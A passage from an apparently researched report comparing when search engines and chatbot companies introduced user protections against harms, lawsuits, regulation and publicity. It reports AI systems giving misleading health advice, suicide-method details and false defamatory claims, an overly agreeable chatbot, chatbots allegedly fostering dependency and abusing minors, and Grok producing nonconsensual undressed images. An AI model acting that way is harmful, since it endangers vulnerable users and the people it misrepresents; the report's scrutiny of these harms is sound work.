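| SafeSearch filter | 2000 | Calls for a family-friendly search engine | The searcher | Often |
| Poison control number | Around the start of 2010 | A mother's comment | The searcher's family | Yes |
| Suicide crisis line | 31 March 2010 | A suggestion inside Google | The searcher | Yes |
| Blocking of child-abuse searches | 18 November 2013 | The UK government | Abused children | Yes |
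| Removal of intimate images shared without consent | 19 June 2015 | Victims' accounts and growing public attention | The person pictured | Rarely |
| Ranking changes against offensive and misleading results | 25 April 2017 | News reports | Searchers and the groups attacked | Sometimes |
| Limits on AI-written answers | Late May 2024 | Social media posts | The searcher | Rarely |
| Removal of two AI-written health answers | By 11 January 2026 | A newspaper investigation | The searcher | It shows the topic but not the error |

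The first few protections came before any major lawsuit, but after people knew about the harms. Section 230 partly explains the lack of lawsuits, because it made it hard to sue a search engine over other people's web pages.

### A filter built from weighted words

Edelman's *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch* reports that Google was facing calls to exclude explicit content when it built SafeSearch. Matt Cutts, the engineer who wrote the first version, explained its simple method in a talk transcribed in Seolium's *What is SafeSearch and how does it work?* The program gave certain words a weight, added up the weights on a page, and treated the page as pornographic if the total was too high for its length. Cutts said this caught a surprisingly large share of the pornography on the web.

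The filter was also cheap. HuffPost, citing a book by Steven Levy, reports that Cutts's colleagues were too busy to look for sites the filter had missed, so his wife baked cookies for those who found some. The big pornography sites accepted the filter because they didn't want children to visit by accident either.

The filter also hid many harmless pages. In 2003 Edelman ran about 2,500 searches and found 15,796 web addresses that SafeSearch left out. Some were explicit, but the list also included the websites of the US Congress and the National Middle School Association.

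Users had to turn on Google's full filter themselves. The default setting was supposed to remove explicit images, but Edelman found that it made no apparent difference, even in searches for explicit material, so a family that never opened the settings got little protection. Google (2007) later wrote that when a child actively looks for objectionable content, parents are "primarily responsible" for finding a solution.

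### Phone numbers above the results

A mother told Google that it took her a while to find the emergency number when she searched for help after her child swallowed something she thought was poisonous. Google then began showing the US poison control number above the results for searches such as "poison emergency", according to ABC News (2010).

A few months later, on 31 March 2010, Google began showing a suicide prevention line's number in response to searches that suggested a person was in danger. The idea came from inside the company, according to eSchool News' *‘Suicide’ query prompts Google to offer hotline number* (2010). The number appeared by default, and MediaPost's *Google Takes On Home And Health Emergencies* noted that Google placed it above both the advertisements and the results.

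In December 2005, Recupero, Harms and Noble were already testing what a suicidal person might find through search engines, including forums that encourage suicide, for their paper *Googling Suicide*. Google could have shown a phone number then for almost nothing. The low cost made the change easy once somebody proposed it, but it doesn't explain the delay of more than four years. The poison control number probably helped by giving Google's staff a precedent.

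SafeSearch and the two phone numbers cost little, and searchers wanted them. Google could often recognize the danger from the search terms alone. The protections also conflicted little with revenue. Google launched AdWords, its self-service advertising system, in the same year as SafeSearch, according to Search Engine Land's *2000 In Review*, but the filter was optional, so it didn't turn away people who wanted explicit results. Few advertisers would have paid much to appear beside a search about suicide. If these conditions explain why Google acted early, protections that don't meet them should come later and require more outside pressure.

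### A threat of legislation in 2013

Searches for images of child sexual abuse are often easy to recognise, and the images are illegal, so blocking them threatened no legitimate revenue. Google and Microsoft still resisted for months. According to The Independent, they said that blocking "couldn't and shouldn't be done" until the UK prime minister, David Cameron, threatened to legislate.

On 18 November 2013, just before a British summit on internet safety, Google and Microsoft jointly announced that they were blocking child abuse search results. Hui (2013) reported in *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results* that Google had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 search terms. A further 13,000 terms would bring up warnings and directions to help.

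This protection took much more work than adding a phone number. Google put more than 200 people to work on it for three months, according to The Next Web's *Google and Microsoft take steps to block Internet search results* (2013). If they all worked on it full time, that comes to about 50 years of labour. There was also no user demand, because the people typing these searches weren't the ones who needed protecting. The case mostly fits the explanation, although the companies also had objections unrelated to cost.

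Some doubts about blocking were reasonable. Channel 4 News (2013) reported in *Google and Bing pledge to block online child abuse images* that experts expected it to have a minimal effect. Abbany (2013) explained in *No light on the darknet* that most child abuse material travelled directly between users' computers, where a search engine couldn't block it.

### Google's reluctance to judge the web

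In June 2015 Google agreed to remove from its results intimate images published without the consent of the person pictured. This should have been an easy decision, since Google already removed pages showing child pornography or social security numbers. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, said the new policy was "not a huge expansion", and few people were likely to misuse it, according to Fortune (2015).

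Yet victims had waited a long time. A commenter on Google's *"Revenge porn" and Search* (2015) described two years of living with such videos in the search results. Google seems to have held back on principle. In the announcement, Singhal (2015), who ran Google's search division, wrote that the company's philosophy had always been that "Search should reflect the whole web". He made an exception for these images because they "serve only to degrade the victims".

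The policy is hard to trace to one trigger. Singhal mentioned "many troubling stories", and Fortune noted that more states were passing criminal laws. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Google joined fight against revenge porn*, the law professor Danielle Citron pointed to six months of growing public awareness.

People typically searched for the victim's name, which gave Google no indication of the danger. Victims therefore had to find a form and submit the address of each page, and the images stayed on the original websites.

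The same reluctance delayed action on hateful results. At a public panel in August 2011, Google's search leaders discussed an antisemitic site that had reached the top of the results. According to Stark (2011), in *Silicon Valley*, they could have removed it by hand but preferred to improve the ranking algorithm, partly because removing sites one at a time wouldn't work at Google's scale.

In late 2016, news reports showed that some searches about the Holocaust returned denial sites near the top of the results. The following March, Google told the people who rate its results how to flag offensive and inaccurate pages. Their ratings help engineers check whether a new algorithm works. Google was already developing algorithms for the problem, which affected about 0.1% of searches, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Algorithms Now Target Offensive, Upsetting, Inaccurate & Hateful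 Results* (2017).

On 25 April Google announced the ranking changes and put the share of affected searches at about 0.25%. It also gave users two new ways to report bad results (Roberts, 2017). In March, large advertisers had left YouTube, which Google owns, over extremist videos, and this may have added to the pressure. But Google had known about the problem in search for at least five and a half years.

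Cost and revenue therefore explain only part of the delay in these two cases. Google also had to accept that protecting people from certain web pages was its job.

### The AI Overviews of May 2024

AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google places above the ordinary links. They weaken the argument that a search engine only reflects the web, because Google's own system writes the text.

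Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in mid-May 2024. 9to5Google (2024) reported that they seemed to appear less often than in the trial a year earlier, so Google may have restricted them before the public errors. Within days, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google's post *AI Overviews*, published about two weeks after the launch, explains some of the failures. Almost nobody had ever asked how many rocks a person should eat, so little serious writing on the question existed. A geological software company's website had republished a satirical article about it, and the AI Overview relied on that article. The pizza advice came from a discussion forum.

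Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, relied less on satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of query. It also said that many of the screenshots were fake, and that it had found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers, but not answers that were merely wrong.

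The company said it had tested the feature extensively, but that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". This is the argument for iterative deployment. It is fairly convincing for the question about rocks, but less so for the pizza advice, because a tester could have foreseen that forums contain jokes.

These restrictions are compatible with the revenue condition. Google was preparing to put advertisements in AI Overviews, according to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, but it still cut the Overviews back within two weeks. A narrow restriction costs Google almost nothing, because it can drop the AI answer for one kind of query and show ordinary links instead, while the mockery was hurting a product that Google wanted people to trust.

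### Health answers in 2026

Errors in health information are harder to notice than advice to put glue on pizza. On 12 November 2025, BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) warned about AI summaries of medical information and urged regulators to hold them to accuracy standards. No known change followed. On 2 January 2026, The Guardian reported specific misleading answers, including some for people with cancer and liver disease. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) confirms the date of the Guardian report.

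Nine days later the newspaper reported that Google had removed the AI answers to two questions about the normal range for liver tests. The answers had listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so somebody with liver disease might have mistaken their results for normal and delayed treatment. According to Gizmodo, Google said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That could be true even if the answers misled patients to whom the listed ranges didn't apply.

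Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that the removal covered only specific phrases. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information* reported that slightly different wording could still produce an AI answer. In 2024, Google had said that it doesn't simply fix queries "one by one", but it appears to have done roughly that here.

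The Guardian later found that Google didn't show a warning when users first saw medical advice in an AI Overview. Google did not deny this, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. McPhee (August 2026) reported in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that AI summaries of health searches were still extensive enough to draw visitors away from charities' websites.

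These cases show that knowing a query's topic isn't enough. Google can easily recognize a question about liver tests as a health question, but a searcher who can't tell that the answer omits something important has no reason to complain. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when such guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform. The Guardian's reporters had to find the errors, and Google's known removals matched their examples.

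In other cases the query doesn't even mention the topic. In early July 2026 people searched for news of a former television presenter's brother, who had died by suicide. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* that the AI Overview began with details that British media guidelines tell journalists to avoid. A search marketing specialist saw and described the problem on the Tuesday night, and Tobitt's publication got a similar answer on the Thursday morning. The searches named a relative and didn't mention suicide, so a system that looks for worrying phrases would have missed them.

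### Regulators and lawsuits over AI answers

In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without losing their place in the ordinary results. Google planned to offer the option worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). The order protects publishers' businesses but does little to protect searchers.

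Lawsuits have recently become more of a threat. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, and Google is challenging the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). In July a US judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*).

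False statements about a named person meet few of the conditions for early action. The query is only a name, and most searchers don't know enough to spot the error, so someone who does has to report it. Even then, the model may produce a new version of the error the next day.

James Keene, an author who says he once worked undercover for the FBI, alleges in his complaint that Google told users in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murder. The case had reached federal court by September 2025. A judge let part of it proceed a year later, and Keene amended the complaint in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

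Rulings like these raise the chance that Google will have to pay, so Shavell's model predicts that the company will take more care over what appears about people in AI Overviews. The rulings are too recent to test that prediction. But if Keene's unproven account is right, filing a lawsuit wasn't enough by itself to stop the false statements, which continued until at least late September 2026, a year after his case reached federal court.

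## Chatbots: protections set against deaths, investigations and lawsuits

Character.AI opened its companion chatbot service to the public in September 2022 and faced its first wrongful death suit 25 months later, whereas Instagram was 13 years old when a coalition of states sued Meta. Chatbot companies have gone through launches, deaths, lawsuits and repeated redesigns in about four years, and the gaps between many of these events can be counted in days.

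Much of what the public knows about the deaths comes from families' legal complaints, whose allegations no court has yet tested. The parties rarely dispute the dates of a death and a lawsuit, but they usually dispute whether a chatbot contributed to the death. No jury has decided that question in either of the two best-known cases.

### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer died on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued 237 days later, on 22 October, according to the court's stamp on *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024). *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) notes that the New York Times first reported the suit, which was public by the next day. In Molly Russell's case, the publicity came 14 months after the death, and nobody sued Instagram in between. In Setzer's case, the suit and the publicity came together, so we can't use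 the dates to separate their effects.

On 23 October Character.AI posted its condolences with a link to a list of new safety features. A pop-up would direct users to a crisis line when they typed certain words related to suicide or self-harm, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company also promised better detection of inappropriate content, especially for users under 18. These changes came 238 days after the death and one day after the suit.

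Such features take more than a day to design and test. Character.AI said it had been investing in safety for six months, which would put the start of that work in April, about eight weeks after Setzer's death. The company may also have known that the suit was coming, because reporters normally ask for comment before they publish. But development time doesn't adequately excuse the delay in adding the pop-up, because Google had been showing a crisis line in response to worrying searches since 2010 and Character.AI had been running for two years.

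Garcia's own complaint describes earlier safeguards that she considers inadequate, including a content filter and a small notice that everything the characters said was made up. She also alleges that Character.AI changed its settings around July 2024, when its rating in Apple's App Store rose to 17+. She alleges this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Her evidence includes several one-star reviews from that summer complaining about the new filters.

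If she is right, the company tightened its product about three months before anyone sued. A business deal may have contributed, since a company negotiating one has a commercial reason to look safer. On 2 August the founders announced a $2.7 billion agreement with Google. According to Garcia, the new rating didn't keep children out. On 15 August somebody testing the service for her opened an account as a 13-year-old. The filter activated eight times, but she alleges that the chatbot remained abusive.

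Character.AI next announced a separate model for teenagers on 12 December 2024, three days after families in Texas sued and 51 days after Garcia did. The 51-day lag is more informative, because Garcia's suit could have prompted the model, whereas the Texas suit came too late. The company said it had developed the model "in the past month", according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). That puts the start of the work around mid-November, several weeks after Garcia sued but before the Texas families did.

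Character.AI announced parental controls alongside the new model, which steered teenagers away from romantic conversations, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Futurism reported that the company had also promised to notify users after an hour of chatting. If a month was enough time to develop the model, the company could have built one long before anybody sued.

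On 21 May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. The decision raised Character.AI's chance of having to pay, much as *Lemmon v. Snap* had for Snap. Snap dropped its little-used speed filter within 44 days of that ruling, while Character.AI took 161 days to announce its ban on open-ended chat for minors. Character.AI may have taken longer because the change would cost it more, since open-ended chat was its main product.

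The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025, 372 days after Garcia's suit and 609 days after her son's death. The ban took effect on 25 November. Until then, Character.AI limited minors' chat time, starting at two hours a day, and it planned to identify minors with its own age assurance methods, according to The Record's *Character.AI to prevent minors from accessing its chatbots*. Garcia said the ban came "about three years too late", which makes sense if counted from Character.AI's launch, 37 months before the announcement.

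Several events came between the judge's ruling and the ban. The Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry 48 days before Character.AI announced the ban. Five days after the inquiry began, Garcia (2025) told senators that chatbot companies had intentionally designed their products to hook children. Senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions one day before the announcement. A company is unlikely to decide overnight to exclude minors from its main product, so the bill is probably the least important of these events. Character.AI presented the ban as a precedent for the industry and said it was going further than its peers, according to Fortune.

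In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The ban was already in effect, so the settlements can't have caused it, although the prospect of negotiating with bereaved parents might have. The settlements also make it less likely that the public will ever see the internal documents showing when Character.AI started planning the ban.

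### OpenAI before and after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) on 26 August, 137 days later, and the press covered it the same day. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT in several ways that year. In the spring it withdrew an update that had made the model too agreeable. On 4 August, 115 days after Raine's death and 22 days before the suit, it introduced break reminders. The post announcing them admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and said the new model gave fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. These changes support the companies' view because OpenAI was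 correcting problems it had found in its own product, but none of them was specifically for teenagers.

OpenAI announced the details of its parental controls for teenagers seven days after the suit and released the controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit and 171 days after the death. It had begun building family controls earlier in the year, so the suit can't have prompted the whole project. But OpenAI's public plans changed during those five weeks, and that change is more informative than the 34-day lag.

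On the day of the suit, OpenAI described parental controls as a way for parents to understand and shape how their teenagers used ChatGPT. It didn't mention alerts to parents, although it was considering letting users name a contact ChatGPT could reach in severe cases. It also said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. A week later, OpenAI announced that the planned controls would include alerts to parents when a teenager was in acute distress.

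OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that, by the release, the company was also working out when to contact emergency services if it detected a threat to a teenager's life and couldn't reach a parent. OpenAI may have been planning these additions privately, but they suggest that events after 26 August affected both what the controls did and when OpenAI announced them.

The lawsuit was one of several possible influences. OpenAI said it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the controls. Both were reviewing its restructuring plan at the time, which gave them leverage over the company that a bereaved family lacked. The Senate hearing took place 13 days before the release.

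### What the Raines asked for

The Raines asked the court for damages and for an order requiring changes to ChatGPT. The table compares the main changes they requested with what OpenAI has released, just as the Design Code's text was compared with the features that followed it.

| The Raines' request | Closest protection from OpenAI | Lag after the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Age prediction, which estimates a user's age | 147 days |
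| Parental consent and parental controls for all minors | Optional controls that both parent and teenager must accept | 34 days |
| Mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts to parents with linked accounts, after human review | 34 days |
| Fixed refusals of self-harm requests that users can't get round | Further training of the model | About 38 days |
| Automatic end to some conversations about self-harm | None known | None |
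| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | None known | None |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | None known | None |

OpenAI released weaker versions of several things the family wanted. The Raines asked for reports to all parents of minors in danger, but OpenAI alerts only parents who have linked their accounts and haven't opted out. The company hasn't announced anything like the quarterly independent audits the family requested. Some gaps may have reasons other than commercial caution. Cutting off a conversation with a suicidal person could leave them more isolated, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to guide people towards help instead.

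The partial match is weaker evidence here than it was for the Design Code, because parental controls and age checks are obvious requests and lawmakers were asking for similar things. The alerts to parents are the most suggestive match, since OpenAI first promised them a week after the Raines asked for them.

The suit didn't make OpenAI more cautious about everything. In October 2025, about seven weeks after the Raines sued, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was satisfied with ChatGPT's ability to mitigate "serious mental health issues" and planned to relax some restrictions for adults. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that his announcement came barely a month after OpenAI had promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

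### From optional controls to a teenage version

Parental controls protected few teenagers at first, because both the parent and the teenager had to agree to link their accounts. Users who gave their age as under 18 got some extra protections without linking accounts, but teenagers who had claimed to be adults did not. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that, until it could predict users' ages, parental controls would be the most effective way to put teenagers into the version meant for them.

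OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September 2025, 21 days after the suit and the day of the Senate hearing. It began releasing the system on 20 January 2026, 147 days after the suit and 284 days after Raine's death. By then OpenAI faced seven more suits over psychological harm, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). Those suits came in November, after the announcement, so they could not have prompted the system, but they may have encouraged the company to finish it.

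Trusted Contact took even longer. After the Raine suit, OpenAI chose connecting users with people they trust as one of its four areas of focus, and on 2 September 2025 it previewed its plans for the next 120 days. That period ended on 31 December, but OpenAI didn't begin releasing Trusted Contact until 7 May 2026, 254 days after the suit.

On 13 July 2026 OpenAI started telling parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update in OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian version of its parental controls announcement. Florida had sued the company the month before.

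The largest change for minors was ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI released on 18 August 2026, 357 days after the Raine suit and 494 days after the death. It covers 13- to 17-year-olds. ChatGPT moves users into it automatically if they give an age in that range or the system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

In this version, OpenAI's rules bar the chatbot from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts related to eating disorders. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, said the aim was to make ChatGPT safe "even if you don't use parental controls", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*. OpenAI introduced this default version 323 days after the optional controls,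 though age prediction had provided some default protections in between.

No single trigger explains the date. Florida's suit, filed about two months before the release, may have made it more urgent, but the project also built on age prediction and on rules for under-18s that OpenAI had already written. Ortutay also describes an earlier test, in 2025, in which a watchdog group's researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and ChatGPT gave them detailed, dangerous advice. Those findings gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its rules for minors even without a lawsuit.

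OpenAI also had a commercial reason for releasing ChatGPT for Teens. Much of the product is about homework, and it includes a mode that guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Ortutay noted that helping with schoolwork could give OpenAI more ways into schools. The mid-August release suited the start of the American school year. The states' trial against Meta opened the same day, but nothing is known to connect the two events.

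### The Raine case and the states' suits

No court has ordered OpenAI to add any of these features. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said he had told the chatbot about risk factors for self-harm that predated his use of it by several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it filed the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

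The case has moved much more slowly than ChatGPT has changed. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 other suits, despite an objection from one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The suits come from several California counties and allege that GPT-4o was a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, another judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) adds that Microsoft is also a defendant.

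If the Raine suit influenced OpenAI, then, it did so through publicity and the prospect of paying damages.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued too, 57 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. They allege that ChatGPT has failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. OpenAI disputes that it has neglected safety and points to protections it has already released.

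Because the states are suing over what OpenAI told the public, announcing a safety feature carries legal risk. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints describe some of OpenAI's guardrails as easy to bypass. If a company announces a protection before it works well, a state may cite the announcement as another unfounded claim. This gives companies a reason to test safety features first, but it could also make them less willing to talk about those features.

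In their accusations about data, the states say OpenAI didn't take appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. OpenAI's age prediction system addresses that, but it uses more information about the same children. The claims will proceed in nine state courts, and judges could rule differently. It is too early to say whether the October suits will lead to any new protections.

### Meta, Grok, Gemini and Replika

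On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta had already deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them, so measuring the lag from publication would miss Meta's first change.

Fifteen days after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers or talk to them romantically. It also limited which characters teenagers could use. No family's lawsuit is known to have prompted these rules, but a senator had opened an investigation and dozens of attorneys general had written to AI companies. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. The New Mexico order made part of this a legal requirement in August 2026, almost a year after the Reuters report.

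Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of women to show them undressed or in bikinis, and X published the results. On 9 January 2026 X restricted Grok's image tools there to paying subscribers, which critics said only turned the abuse into a paid service. On 14 January X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people in this way. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian officials had opened investigations. One of the women filed a well-known lawsuit the day after X's announcement, so government action and publicity explain the timing of the ban much better than litigation does.

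Google's Gemini is closer to the pattern the parents describe. In March 2026 a father filed the first wrongful death suit over the chatbot, after the death of his adult son. About a month later, Google announced that Gemini would make it quicker for users in distress to reach crisis services. But Google had been a defendant in Garcia's suit since October 2024, so it already knew that chatbots could lead to such claims.

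The case of Replika, a companion chatbot, shows that a regulator can act quickly without a death or a lawsuit. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of any real age check. Within weeks Replika had removed sexual role-play for users generally. Many adults were upset, and in March the company restored it for people who had joined before February. The regulator was largely concerned about minors in Italy, but removing role-play affected adults worldwide and did little to establish anyone's age.

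### Protections without a lawsuit against the company

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is not among the companies that Peart and colleagues list as defendants in lawsuits over users' deaths and delusions. Yet it reported that the share of appropriate responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 56% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% with Opus 4.5.

Anthropic released the first of these models three weeks before the Raine suit and the second three months after it. OpenAI was improving its own model during the same autumn. Perhaps both companies had learned more about these conversations. Anthropic may also have realized from the suits against OpenAI and Character.AI what it might have to pay. This contrast shows that a developer can improve its safeguards without being sued itself, but not that it would have done so if nobody had been sued.

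OpenAI's self-harm training is a clearer example because the company says it began in early 2023, well over a year before Garcia filed her suit. Companies seem most willing to add this kind of protection early, perhaps because it blocks a few answers without limiting how long people use the product.

OpenAI also released its Sora video app with parental controls on 30 September 2025. Parents could restrict direct messages and continuous video scrolling from the start, whereas ChatGPT's parental controls came almost three years after its launch. OpenAI had released ChatGPT's controls only the day before, which meant that much of the work was already done. A lawsuit over one product may therefore lead a company to protect users of its next product earlier.

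### The nearest event to each feature

The table lists the main protections by date. The third column shows the time from the death in the first such suit against the company, and the fourth shows the time from the suit. For Character.AI, these are Setzer's death and Garcia's suit, and for OpenAI, Raine's death and his parents' suit.

| Safety feature | Date | Lag after the death | Before or after the suit | Nearest earlier event |
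|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika removes sexual role-play | February 2023 | No known death | No known suit | Italian regulator's order |
| Character.AI adds crisis pop-up | 23 October 2024 | 238 days | 1 day after | Garcia's suit |
| Character.AI introduces teen model | 12 December 2024 | 288 days | 51 days after | Texas suit, 3 days earlier |
| OpenAI adds break reminders | 4 August 2025 | 115 days | 22 days before | OpenAI's own findings about GPT-4o |
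| Meta changes rules for teenagers' chats | 29 August 2025 | Not applicable | No known suit over a death | Letter from attorneys general, days earlier |
| OpenAI releases parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 171 days | 34 days after | Senate hearing, 13 days earlier |
| Character.AI announces ban for minors | 29 October 2025 | 609 days | 372 days after | Senate bill, 1 day earlier |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | No known death | No known suit | New York's law takes effect, 19 days earlier |
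| X restricts Grok's image editing for all users | 14 January 2026 | Not applicable | 1 day before a well-known suit over images | Official investigations, the same week |
| OpenAI begins age prediction | 20 January 2026 | 284 days | 147 days after | California's SB 243 takes effect, 19 days earlier |
| Google speeds up Gemini's crisis help | April 2026 | About 6 months | About a month after | The suit |
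| OpenAI begins Trusted Contact | 7 May 2026 | 391 days | 254 days after | No clear event |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | 494 days | 357 days after | Florida's suit, about 2 months earlier |

At Character.AI and OpenAI, most of the protections came after the first suit over a death. But the timing of a release is often weak evidence that the most recent event caused it. Character.AI was already developing its teen model when the Texas families sued, and OpenAI had announced age prediction four months before SB 243 took effect. From the autumn of 2025, hearings, bills, investigations and lawsuits were so frequent that almost any release would have come within a few weeks after one of them.

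How long companies took to act after the suits also depended on what they had to change. The crisis pop-up and the parental controls came within five weeks, while age prediction took about five months and Character.AI's ban took a year. Age prediction was harder to build, which fits the companies' view. The ban also needed some age assurance, but its main drawback for the company was losing users, which fits the parents' view better.

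## What companies knew before they acted

In autumn 2019 a Meta researcher recommended making every teenager's Instagram account private by default. Instagram did this for most teenagers in September 2024, after news reports about its internal research and a lawsuit by dozens of states. Meta knew of the danger before those events, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. Possible reasons include concern about losing users, unfinished development work and the lack of a legal deadline.

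Much of what outsiders know about that decision comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for six school districts filed that November. The lawyers wanted to persuade a federal judge not to rule for the social media companies before trial, so they had a strong incentive to pick the most damaging passages from Meta's documents and its employees' sworn testimony.

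After a hearing in January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let a case brought by the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky go ahead. The ruling means a jury could side with the school district, but it doesn't establish that the lawyers' account is correct. According to the court's docket, the lawyers filed partly unsealed versions of some Meta documents in March, so outsiders can read at least some of the quotations in context.

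### The proposal to make teenagers' accounts private

The 2019 recommendation followed interviews with Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost all of them thought younger users and new users should start with private accounts. Meta then asked its growth team, which works to increase the number of users, what effect the change would have. Somebody on the team replied that it would "likely smash engagement".

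Meta again studied making teenagers' accounts private by default in the spring of 2020. The growth team estimated that the change would cause Instagram to lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Meta also estimated that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in private messages. In April, Meta's leaders decided against new defaults. According to the brief, they then asked the researchers for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made".

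When the proposal came up again in August 2020, Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team recommended waiting, because it expected Instagram to lose about 2.2% of its daily teenage users within five years. Meta didn't launch it because "the growth impact was too high", according to an internal document.

This is the strongest evidence that a company knowingly delayed a protection. Five teams made their recommendation before the outcome was known, so hindsight can't have influenced it, and Meta's leaders had estimates of the benefit and the downside. Development time doesn't explain the delay well either, because private accounts already existed and Instagram was already asking young people to choose between a private and a public account at sign-up, according to Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience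 on Instagram* (2021).

Instagram introduced a partial version of private-by-default accounts in July 2021, for new users under 16. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that even this wasn't a true default. New users saw a screen offering both public and private accounts, with private already selected. In Meta's tests, eight out of ten young people kept the private setting.

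The documents suggest that regulators had more to do with the 2021 change than any new research did. The teams that wanted to launch in August 2020 had already listed "regulator expectations" among their reasons. One employee later complained that the change was about "looking good to regulators" so that they wouldn't block a planned Instagram for children under 13. That is only one employee's opinion, but it fits the evidence that Britain's Design Code best explains the July 2021 date. The complaint also suggests that Meta had a commercial reason to please regulators.

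At the states' trial in August 2026, jurors saw an internal Meta document saying that the company sometimes accepted a fine instead of complying with regulators, or complied "in the most minimal or literal way possible", Ortutay reported. Instagram's director of product design said he didn't remember whether he had written it.

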